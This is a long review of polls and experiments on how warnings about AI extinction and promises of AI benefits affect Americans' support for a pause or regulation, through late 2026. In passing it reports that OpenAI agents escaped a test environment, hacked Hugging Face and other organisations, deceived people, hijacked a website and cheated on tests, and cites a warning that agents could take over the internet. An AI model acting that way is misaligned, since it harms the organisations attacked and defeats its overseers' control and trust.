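To compare these experiments, the table gives each effect as a percentage of the full length of the scale.

| Experiment | What people judged | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | General support for AI | −2% (could be chance) | +2% (could be chance) |
| Palm and colleagues | Further development of AI | −11% | +4% |
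| Palm and colleagues | Importance of federal regulation | +4% | No clear change |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +3% | −2% (could be chance) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Subsidies for AI heating and cooling controls | −3% | +8% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on humanity | −5% | +1% (could be chance) |

Some of the imbalance may come from differences between the texts. Brodeur and colleagues note that their good news concerned one use of AI, while their bad news concerned AI in general and so should have broader effects. Even so, neither experiment provides much evidence that good news about AI weakens the demand for rules, so people who want faster development would need more persuasive messages than the ones tested.

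### Telling people about extinction

Unlike those two experiments, the ones Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested messages mainly about extinction. The three experiments, run between February and June 2024, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines that either warned of catastrophes threatening humanity, covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines.

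The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect appeared in the first and third experiments. On a ten-point scale, it was too weak to be sure of, given how many effects the researchers were testing. Whichever headlines people saw, they considered catastrophe less likely than the present harms or the benefits, but thought it would matter about as much if it happened.

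Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does, which critics such as Kayser-Bril had suspected. In their second experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines seemed to think present harms would have less impact, but the larger third experiment did not confirm this. People can apparently worry more about extinction and still worry as much about their jobs.

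These results don't show what people wanted done about AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI, but reported only the effects on beliefs in their article. Believing that AI has slightly more destructive power could make someone want a moratorium or, if they accept the race argument, faster development.

Longer warnings can change some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a "Doomsday" group of 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. They had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society after reading than before, and less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

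The evidence for those two changes is very strong. Judging by the Bayes factors, the change in views about society was about 147,000 times more probable if there was a real effect than if there was none, and the change in confidence about testing was about 37 times more probable. But the researchers couldn't tell whether readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, the danger one would most expect such a packet to bring to mind, because they had asked different questions about control before and after. With only 97 people, a small change would also be hard to detect.

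The fall in confidence about testing matters for policy because many proposals for a moratorium would let development resume once AI passes safety tests. Someone who stops trusting tests has less reason to support such a pause and more reason to want a permanent ban or to give up on regulation. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policy, so their study doesn't show which option participants would favor.

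Their main experiment, on 718 other people, compared descriptions of AI that used human terms, such as "think", with descriptions that avoided them. The wording made little or no difference. A message's content about danger seems to matter much more than whether it makes AI sound like a person. People who choose to attend a talk may change their minds even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard book talk.

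### Fear favors a pause, and hope favors a regulator

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, asked 1,200 Americans directly about a moratorium. She randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read versions of an article saying that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from the dangers to those efforts. The fourth group read no article.

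The article that covered only the dangers raised people's estimates of the risk the most. In the group given this article, 9% gave the risk of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence the highest of seven ratings, versus 2% in the comparison group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was two-thirds lower than in the comparison group. The mixed article had the second-largest effect, and the hopeful one had the smallest.

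The fear article also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Readers were more likely to want the pause if they said the article had frightened them, and less likely if they said it had made them hopeful. The question summarized opinions for and against the pause, so readers had seen objections to it when they answered.

By contrast, all three articles raised support for a federal regulator modeled on the agency that approves new medicines, and the hopeful one raised it the most, though its lead over the others could be chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to believe that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. As the theory of fear appeals predicts, believing that regulation would work increased support for a regulator. Fear also increased it.

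In one of these results, hope that safety work will succeed made people want a moratorium less, although under the simple model of the gamble it should make them want one more. They may have concluded that researchers already had the problem under control, or that a regulator could deal with it without stopping development. Or they may not have thought about the value of waiting.

The hopeful article was about making AI safer, not about curing aging or ending poverty, so the experiment can't show how people respond to promises of utopia. Johanna used only one article for each emotion, and the articles could have differed in other ways that mattered. She could not assign feelings at random. People who already favored a pause might have been more likely to report fear, which would make fear look more influential than it was. She acknowledged that she had tested too many things without firm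 hypotheses and urged caution about the results.

### Whether people believe what they hear

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested longer scripts on focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how badly a warning can do when listeners don't trust the person giving it. The first-round script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei on the danger of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

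Before the second round, news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other organizations and used deception. Engagious replaced the warnings from company heads with a plain account of that incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed talk of future catastrophes as scaremongering.

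It's hard to say how much the incident contributed, because the test wasn't randomized and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, held only a few sessions and published no scores. The result is still plausible, since a listener who suspects that Altman's warnings are advertising can't as easily dismiss an event that embarrassed his company.

Even in the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government safety tests, a switch for turning AI off in a crisis and more say for citizens over data centers. None of the six was a moratorium. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which follows from their fear because such an agreement is meant to restrain both countries.

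Engagious also tested a script that promised exponential progress in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims, and they also rejected the ideas that AI would solve its own energy problem and be an endlessly patient tutor for children. This fits the distrust found in polls. If listeners believe the warning but not the promise, a message containing both should have much the same effect as a warning alone.

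The 2020 experiment gives some reason to doubt that. People who read both of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences were 0.14 points more favorable to AI than people who read only the frightening one, so the promise may have partly offset the threat. However, the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Americans may also have become more suspicious of such promises since 2020.

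In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, which does opinion research, reported in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that some people objected to the comparison because they considered war and pandemics much bigger problems. It added that these people might still support action to reduce the risk from AI, but that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash.

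### Why extinction came last in a ranking

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation tested which warnings Americans found most compelling, and extinction came last. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) gave 1,063 people 15 questions each. For each question, people saw four messages picked at random from 18 and chose the most and least compelling. There were three messages on each of six themes.

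Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and extinction did badly. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, but campaigners dispute this.

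A ranking like this only compares the messages with each other, so it can't show how much any of them changes people's minds. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 of every 100 people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10. If most people could sense the difference, the extinction message would come last by a wide margin despite working almost as well. The ranking could look the same if neither message persuaded anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group and did not ask people for their opinions before and after the messages.

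People are also poor judges of what would persuade them. Even if they judged correctly, the ranking would not show which policy each message would lead them to support. A parent alarmed by a message about chatbots and children might want only age limits. Fewer people might find a message about extinction compelling, but those who do would have much more reason to want superintelligence banned. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, audits and legal liability that also reduce the larger danger, but admit it may produce only superficial measures.

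The researchers attribute the extinction message's poor result partly to a reluctance to think about death. They suggest that people who hear "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe. They also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. In Tannenbaum's pooled experiments, however, messages that mentioned death worked better when the recommended action raised people's self-esteem, as campaigning to save humanity might well do.

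The ranking and the Oxford experiment are therefore compatible. Most people may find extinction less gripping than jobs, but an article about extinction may still make them more favorable to a pause. The ranking is more useful for predicting which messages people will share or act on, while the randomized experiments are better evidence of how a message affects people who read it.

### Testing both extremes together

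People who hear both sides of the argument about AI in less extreme terms tend to choose safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare, then chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, put government or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

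A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety held in all three areas of use and was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally.

The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to be sure of. This pattern roughly fits the simple model of the gamble if people in poorer countries have more to gain from growth. But within countries, people with high incomes, higher education and professional jobs cared less about safety than others did, while the model predicts that well-off people would care more. They may expect a larger share of the benefits.

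Everyone in Lundgren and Tallberg's study read the balanced account, so they can't show what difference it made. The Future of Life Institute's survey has the same limitation. Safer policing is also a much smaller benefit than the end of disease. Bingaman and colleagues had a comparison group and mentioned both extremes, but gave each only a sentence. A proper test of the all-or-nothing belief would describe both extremes more fully and include a comparison group that didn't read the description.

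It would need at least five groups, chosen at random:

- people who read nothing about AI beyond a definition
- people who read an article on how superintelligence could kill everyone
- people who read an article on how it could end disease, aging and poverty
- people who read both
- people who read both, along with an argument that little in between is likely

The last group matters most because only it would read the full all-or-nothing belief. Comparing it with people who read both articles without the argument that rules out a middle outcome would show whether that argument changes what people want. The articles should be about as long as those Palm and colleagues used, and they should use believable evidence, such as a real incident to illustrate the danger and a specific disease to illustrate the promise.

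Afterward, all participants should choose one policy from a list that ranges from acceleration to a permanent ban. A separate question should offer a halt that China would also join and that inspectors could verify. The researchers should report how many people chose each policy as well as the average, because the average alone could hide a split between people who want faster development and people who want a ban.

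Researchers should also ask participants how likely they think each extreme is, how much better than ordinary life the good one would be, and whether a moratorium would work. Otherwise, a null result would be hard to interpret, because readers might have believed both articles and found that they balanced, or might have believed neither. Asking the policy question again a few weeks later, after participants had heard some counterarguments, would show whether any effect lasted.

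The experiment would need roughly 4,000 people, about 800 in each group, to test whether the two articles' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The same chance of detecting a difference half that size would require four times as many people.

The simple model of the gamble predicts that adding the promise to the warning would make people more willing to accept faster development. But the climate study *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* cautiously proposed that describing contrasting futures in one message can make the good one seem less achievable. If the same happens with AI, people who read about paradise right after reading about extinction may find paradise harder to believe in, and the promise would then do little to weaken support for a moratorium.

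## Whether public warnings changed opinion

In an experiment, everyone in a group reads the warning, but in ordinary life many people never hear it, and those who do may hear the president dismiss it the next day. Prominent people have warned Americans about AI in two bursts, in spring 2023 and in September 2026. If either burst changed many minds, answers to a poll question asked in the same words before and after it should have changed. Few pollsters have such a question, and the two that asked one around September 2026 found little change.

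### The open letter of 2023

Soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the proposed six-month pause in three different wordings, and 58% to 61% supported it. YouGov also found that 46% were concerned that AI might end the human race (18% "very" and 28% "somewhat"), a share that hardly changed when it reworded the question.

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a Rethink Priorities report, Elsey and Moss (2023) describe a similar question about a pause that they put to 2,444 adults on April 14. In one version of its question, YouGov had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter. Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. They found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. They thought their more neutral wording might explain the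 lower support. But 60% supported a pause even when YouGov included a short opposing statement, so the counterargument alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The 46% is also hard to interpret. Elsey and Moss pointed out that a "concerned" person might think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. They asked about likelihood and worry separately and got much lower numbers. In daily life, 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

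Elsey and Moss also compared people's fears with the policy they wanted, which pollsters in 2026 have mostly not done. In 2023, respondents who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more supportive of a pause, while those who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. These are only correlations, and fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation, because the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause and the least inclined to think extinction likely.

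All of these polls came after the letter, so they can't show whether it changed opinion. The most comparable earlier poll, by Monmouth University in January 2023, had two similar questions. Monmouth found 55% in favor of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and in April Elsey and Moss found 70%. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good was lower in April, at 31% compared with Monmouth's 41%. Differences between the surveys are a more likely explanation than Americans becoming both more positive about AI and more supportive of regulating it within three months. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds more sinister, and offered fewer answers to choose from.

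### Two quieter years

If the 2023 warnings alarmed people, the alarm didn't last in their general view of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, on a question Gallup and Bentley University have repeated since 2023. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually over the same two years.

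People don't seem to have looked into the danger much either. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letter, the CAIS statement on extinction, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides connected with AI chatbots.

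Search data are a rough guide, though. Someone who reads about extinction in a newspaper may feel no need to look it up, or may type different words. The search trends also suited Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead. Still, searches for regulation rose after stories about individual deaths but not after a warning about extinction.

### September 2026

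The second burst of warnings built up over the summer. In early June, Anthropic called on companies to slow or suspend development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) attacked Hugging Face. Late that month, Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of AI risk from "very low" to "low", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* (2026).

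Within a week, the warnings reached a far larger audience. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates his post to September 7.) Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

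Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system do what its builders intend. His post had more than 10 million views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, which cited the BBC. In a follow-up, he said that current models posed a low risk and that he feared a superintelligence produced by AI improving itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were.

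In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He concluded that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for a halt.

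Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning* quotes him calling this step "a great idea". On September 13, President Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen. He accepted that the government could set some guardrails, but he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in The Times of Israel.

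Americans therefore heard the warning and a rebuttal from the president within days of each other. Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, which is close to the reasoning behind a moratorium or slowdown.

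### The same question, before and after

Quinnipiac University and Reuters/Ipsos each asked a question both before and after the September warnings. Gallup and Pew Research Center last asked theirs in the spring and early summer, so their results only show opinion before the warnings. The Gallup and Pew dates come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares several polls based on random samples.

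| Question | Before the warnings | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI has a negative impact (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) | Not yet asked |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% (June 2026) | Not yet asked |

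In the Quinnipiac poll, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good was two points lower in September, after the warnings, than in March. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change in the share expecting more harm was between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The warnings could have had a small effect on this answer, but probably not a large one unless something else offset it.

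The March poll is an early baseline, because the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter, as well as the September warnings, happened between it and the second poll. This makes the effect of the warnings harder to isolate, but it also makes it more surprising that Americans did not become visibly gloomier about AI in their own lives.

The Reuters/Ipsos polls were taken closer together, so they come nearer to isolating the effect of the September warnings. Their results differ by three points, a difference that chance alone could easily produce with 1,000 people in each poll.

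Neither question is about extinction. Someone who became convinced in September that AI might kill everyone by 2030 could still expect it to help her at work until then, and would give Quinnipiac the same answer as before. These results are better evidence that the warnings didn't make people more negative about AI in general than that nobody became more afraid of extinction. A better test would be to ask people about extinction in August and again in late September.

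Two other Quinnipiac results can't be compared to test whether warnings changed opinion, because the questions differed. The March question was about AI in general, including lost jobs and faked videos, and 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned. The September question was about whether AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. The high March figure does suggest that few unconcerned people were left for warnings to persuade, though warnings could still have made mildly concerned people more concerned.

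YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from September 18 to 21, seems to conflict with this, but the concerns may have been rising for a year or more. That would fit Quinnipiac's results well, since the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. People may also have started to take the risks more seriously without changing their minds about AI's overall effect.

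### Liberals became more worried

Opinion can change differently across groups even when the national average is steady. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about AI ending humanity in 2023 and in mid-September 2026. The share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

If about a quarter of adults are liberals, their change alone would add roughly five points to the national figure. That is far less than the 27-point gap between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026. But Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with than AI actually ending the human race.

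The same warnings may have affected the two groups differently, with conservatives following Trump in dismissing them. But the parties had begun to differ over AI well before he replied to Amodei. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were very concerned about AI. Trump's administration had favored light regulation of the industry, which gave Democrats a reason to distrust AI whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

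Support for a pause also seems to have become more partisan. Elsey and Moss found no clear difference by party in 2023. The Politico survey found support 14 points higher on the left than among Trump voters in September 2026. The two surveys used different questions, so only the existence of the gap is informative, not its size. One possible reason is that Republicans in 2023 were judging an appeal to companies, whereas by 2026 their own president had publicly opposed slowing down.

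### Why the pause polls don't form a trend

Fewer Americans chose a pause in September 2026 than had supported one in 2023, even though the warnings had become much more dramatic.

| Poll | What people were judging | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023 | A six-month pause that technology leaders had called for | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | A pause that some technology leaders wanted and others opposed | 51% | 25% |
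| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing because AI is advanced enough, or continuing for large benefits | 48% | 31% |

No two of these polls asked the same thing, so the differences between them may not reflect a change in opinion. Support appears to have fallen by 10 points or more when compared with YouGov's figures, or by 3 when compared with Elsey and Moss's. It appears to have risen if the later poll is the one from September 2026, in which 68% supported the Sanders and Casar bill. In 2023 people judged a single proposal with prominent supporters and a time limit, which was an easier choice for anyone who wanted both safety and cures than Politico's question, which made respondents weigh a pause against the promised benefits.

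The 2023 results show how much such details can matter. The surveys by YouGov and by Elsey and Moss were about the same letter and only weeks apart, yet support differed by 7 to 10 points. A three-point difference between polls more than three years apart, whose wording differed much more, therefore cannot show whether opinion changed.

Even repeating the 2023 question word for word would not entirely solve the problem, because a pause means something different now. Amodei thought that stopping made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI with those models would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who agreed with him could have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported a slowdown in 2026 without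 changing her mind about how dangerous superintelligence would be. In the simple model of the gamble, she would have changed only her estimate of how quickly waiting lowers p.

### What else was worrying people

The large change in opinion came before September 2026, and fear for jobs is a good candidate for its cause. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. The share of people expecting more harm than good rose over the same 11 months.

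Gallup's results show the same pattern, especially among young adults. From 2025 to 2026, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points, to 47%, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points, to 75%. Gallup didn't test whether the same individuals changed both answers, but the two increases are probably related.

Data centers are another local and practical grievance. In a March Quinnipiac University Poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, while 24% supported it. Among the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so opponents who also objected to what the data centers were for could not say so. A voter with a rising electricity bill might well tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without having thought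 about superintelligence.

The summer's incidents are the hardest cause to separate from the warnings, because the warnings were partly about them. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Reuters revealed on the weekend before Coxon resigned that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and used it to cheat in tests. Someone who became more worried that week could have been reacting to Coxon or to the news about the agents. Most people in Engagious's summer focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack, so many Americans may have learned about it only when company heads cited it.

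In October, more people still saw a high risk of concrete harms from AI than of human extinction. In the poll that The Pulse of NH described, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction. The same person can fear all three, but if alarm about AI did grow during 2026, these answers make hacking and unemployment at least as plausible a reason as the warnings about extinction.

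### A book talk at Harvard

One study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the same people about extinction immediately before and after a warning. The warning was a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Nate Soares gave at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin wrote the study together.

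People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Among the 89 people whose earlier and later answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, partly because people had to pick one of seven ranges. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

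People who had heard only a little about the subject changed the most, raising their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to mean much. If newcomers in general are this easily persuaded, warnings could have a larger effect on the wider public, most of whom know little about the argument.

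The audience was very different from the wider public, however. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, they put the risk at about three times the 16.2% average that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov put the same statement to American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed. Newcomers who buy the book or come to the lecture may also be unusually open to persuasion, unlike people who scroll past Hubinger's post.

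The study also had no comparison group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Some of the change could therefore have come from thinking about the question for an hour, or from wanting to please a speaker who was still in the room, though the survey was anonymous. Roughly half of the about 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. Soares was measuring the effect of his own lecture. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits. They did not contact people again, so nobody knows whether the higher estimates lasted a week.

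People answering the question also had to assume that AI companies would continue largely without outside interference. A higher answer therefore means more fear of what happens if nobody intervenes, which is a natural reason to want a moratorium. But the survey had no question about whether people wanted one, and some of the audience may have become more afraid without becoming more convinced that a halt would work.

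## What campaigns have argued and what lawmakers have done

Campaigners who want AI slowed or stopped disagree about whether to tell the public that it could kill everyone. Some say so, while others talk about jobs and children and hope that rules written for those reasons will also reduce the larger danger. People who favor rapid development promise medical cures and economic growth, warn that China will get ahead, or dismiss fears about AI as a panic. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, gave some indication of which messages voters respond to. Congress has so far passed very little of what most Americans tell pollsters they want.

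### Saying extinction plainly

The 2023 CAIS statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask for any particular policy. That made it easy for the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign it and keep building more powerful systems.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares went much further, calling for a worldwide ban. Few people would accept such a drastic measure just to prevent job losses, so campaigners who want it have a good reason to talk about extinction. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would end once both conditions held, so it is closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban.

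According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders told senators on December 2, 2026, that he was no expert but that Congress should listen to people who were. He cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades at 10–20%.

Sanders opposed the gamble but didn't claim to know the odds. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him saying that the fears might be misplaced and AI might benefit humanity, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

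### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

Critics of this approach think most people find extinction too remote or far-fetched to act on. Rethink Priorities looked into why people reject the idea. In its first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time, 31% disagreed. Researchers sorted the explanations of those who disagreed by theme, and one person could mention several. The last column shows the results as shares of everyone in the second survey.

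| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | 1% |

The most common objection was that other things mattered more. The statement partly prompted this answer by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war, but many people brought up climate change on their own. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people put other priorities first, compared with 28% of older people. If this is why people disagree, describing extinction more vividly may not help much, and campaigners would have to convince them that the danger is urgent.

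The hacking incidents of 2026 may have weakened the "not yet" objection. One person had told Rethink Priorities that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably, and another remembered writing a paper about dangerous AI in 1984. Fewer people would probably now give AI's clumsiness as a reason not to worry.

Only about 3% of the whole sample rejected the statement and mentioned AI's benefits, mostly ordinary ones such as better health care. Some of them also wanted AI controlled. People had to bring up the benefits themselves, so the figure could have been higher if someone had first promised them that AI would cure aging. But there is little sign here that hopes of utopia led people to dismiss the warning.

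### Leading with jobs and children

Public First, a political funding network (not the polling firm that surveyed voters for Politico), supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that one of its groups, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Although Anthropic's leaders have warned of catastrophe, the network presents itself as the voice of Americans worried about what AI will do to "kids, workers, consumers" and the economy (quoted in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*, 2026).

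The case for this message is that people already care about these things, and the Seismic Foundation's ranking supports it, with jobs first and extinction last. The risk is that campaigners get only what they ask for. After winning reelection with Public First's help, Representative Valerie Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Those rules might do some good without making superintelligence any safer. But the network also backed Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks, so money raised for everyday concerns can help a lawmaker who works on larger ones.

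Sanders uses both messages. His December speech covered jobs, privacy, children and democracy before the survival of humanity. By March 2026 he had drafted a bill to stop the construction of data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The first finding in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophe. Someone concerned mainly about electricity prices could support the bill without having read that finding.

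### Cures, growth and China

President Trump, arguing for rapid development, predicts in the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution and bring "unbelievable growth". He also describes a race with China that will have only one winner. The investor Marc Andreessen made a moral argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling fears about AI a moral panic and its development an obligation to our children. Both men accept the promise that AI will solve everything but reject the warning that it will kill everyone, and neither tells people to accept a risk of extinction for the sake of the cures.

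The main political group on this side also says little about AI's promise. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the group's advertisements would discuss subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. The cryptocurrency industry used this tactic successfully in 2024. It makes sense for a group that mainly wants friendly lawmakers, but it also suggests that the group's strategists didn't expect praise of AI to win votes.

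When supporters praise AI, they don't always choose the benefits that appeal to voters. On a popular podcast in 2026, Andreessen said that bots never get sick or file complaints with human resources. Big Technology's *AI's Public Relations Emergency* doubted that this would comfort an unemployed graduate living with their parents. A cure for cancer would probably have been a better example, since medicine is the one area where most Americans expect AI to help.

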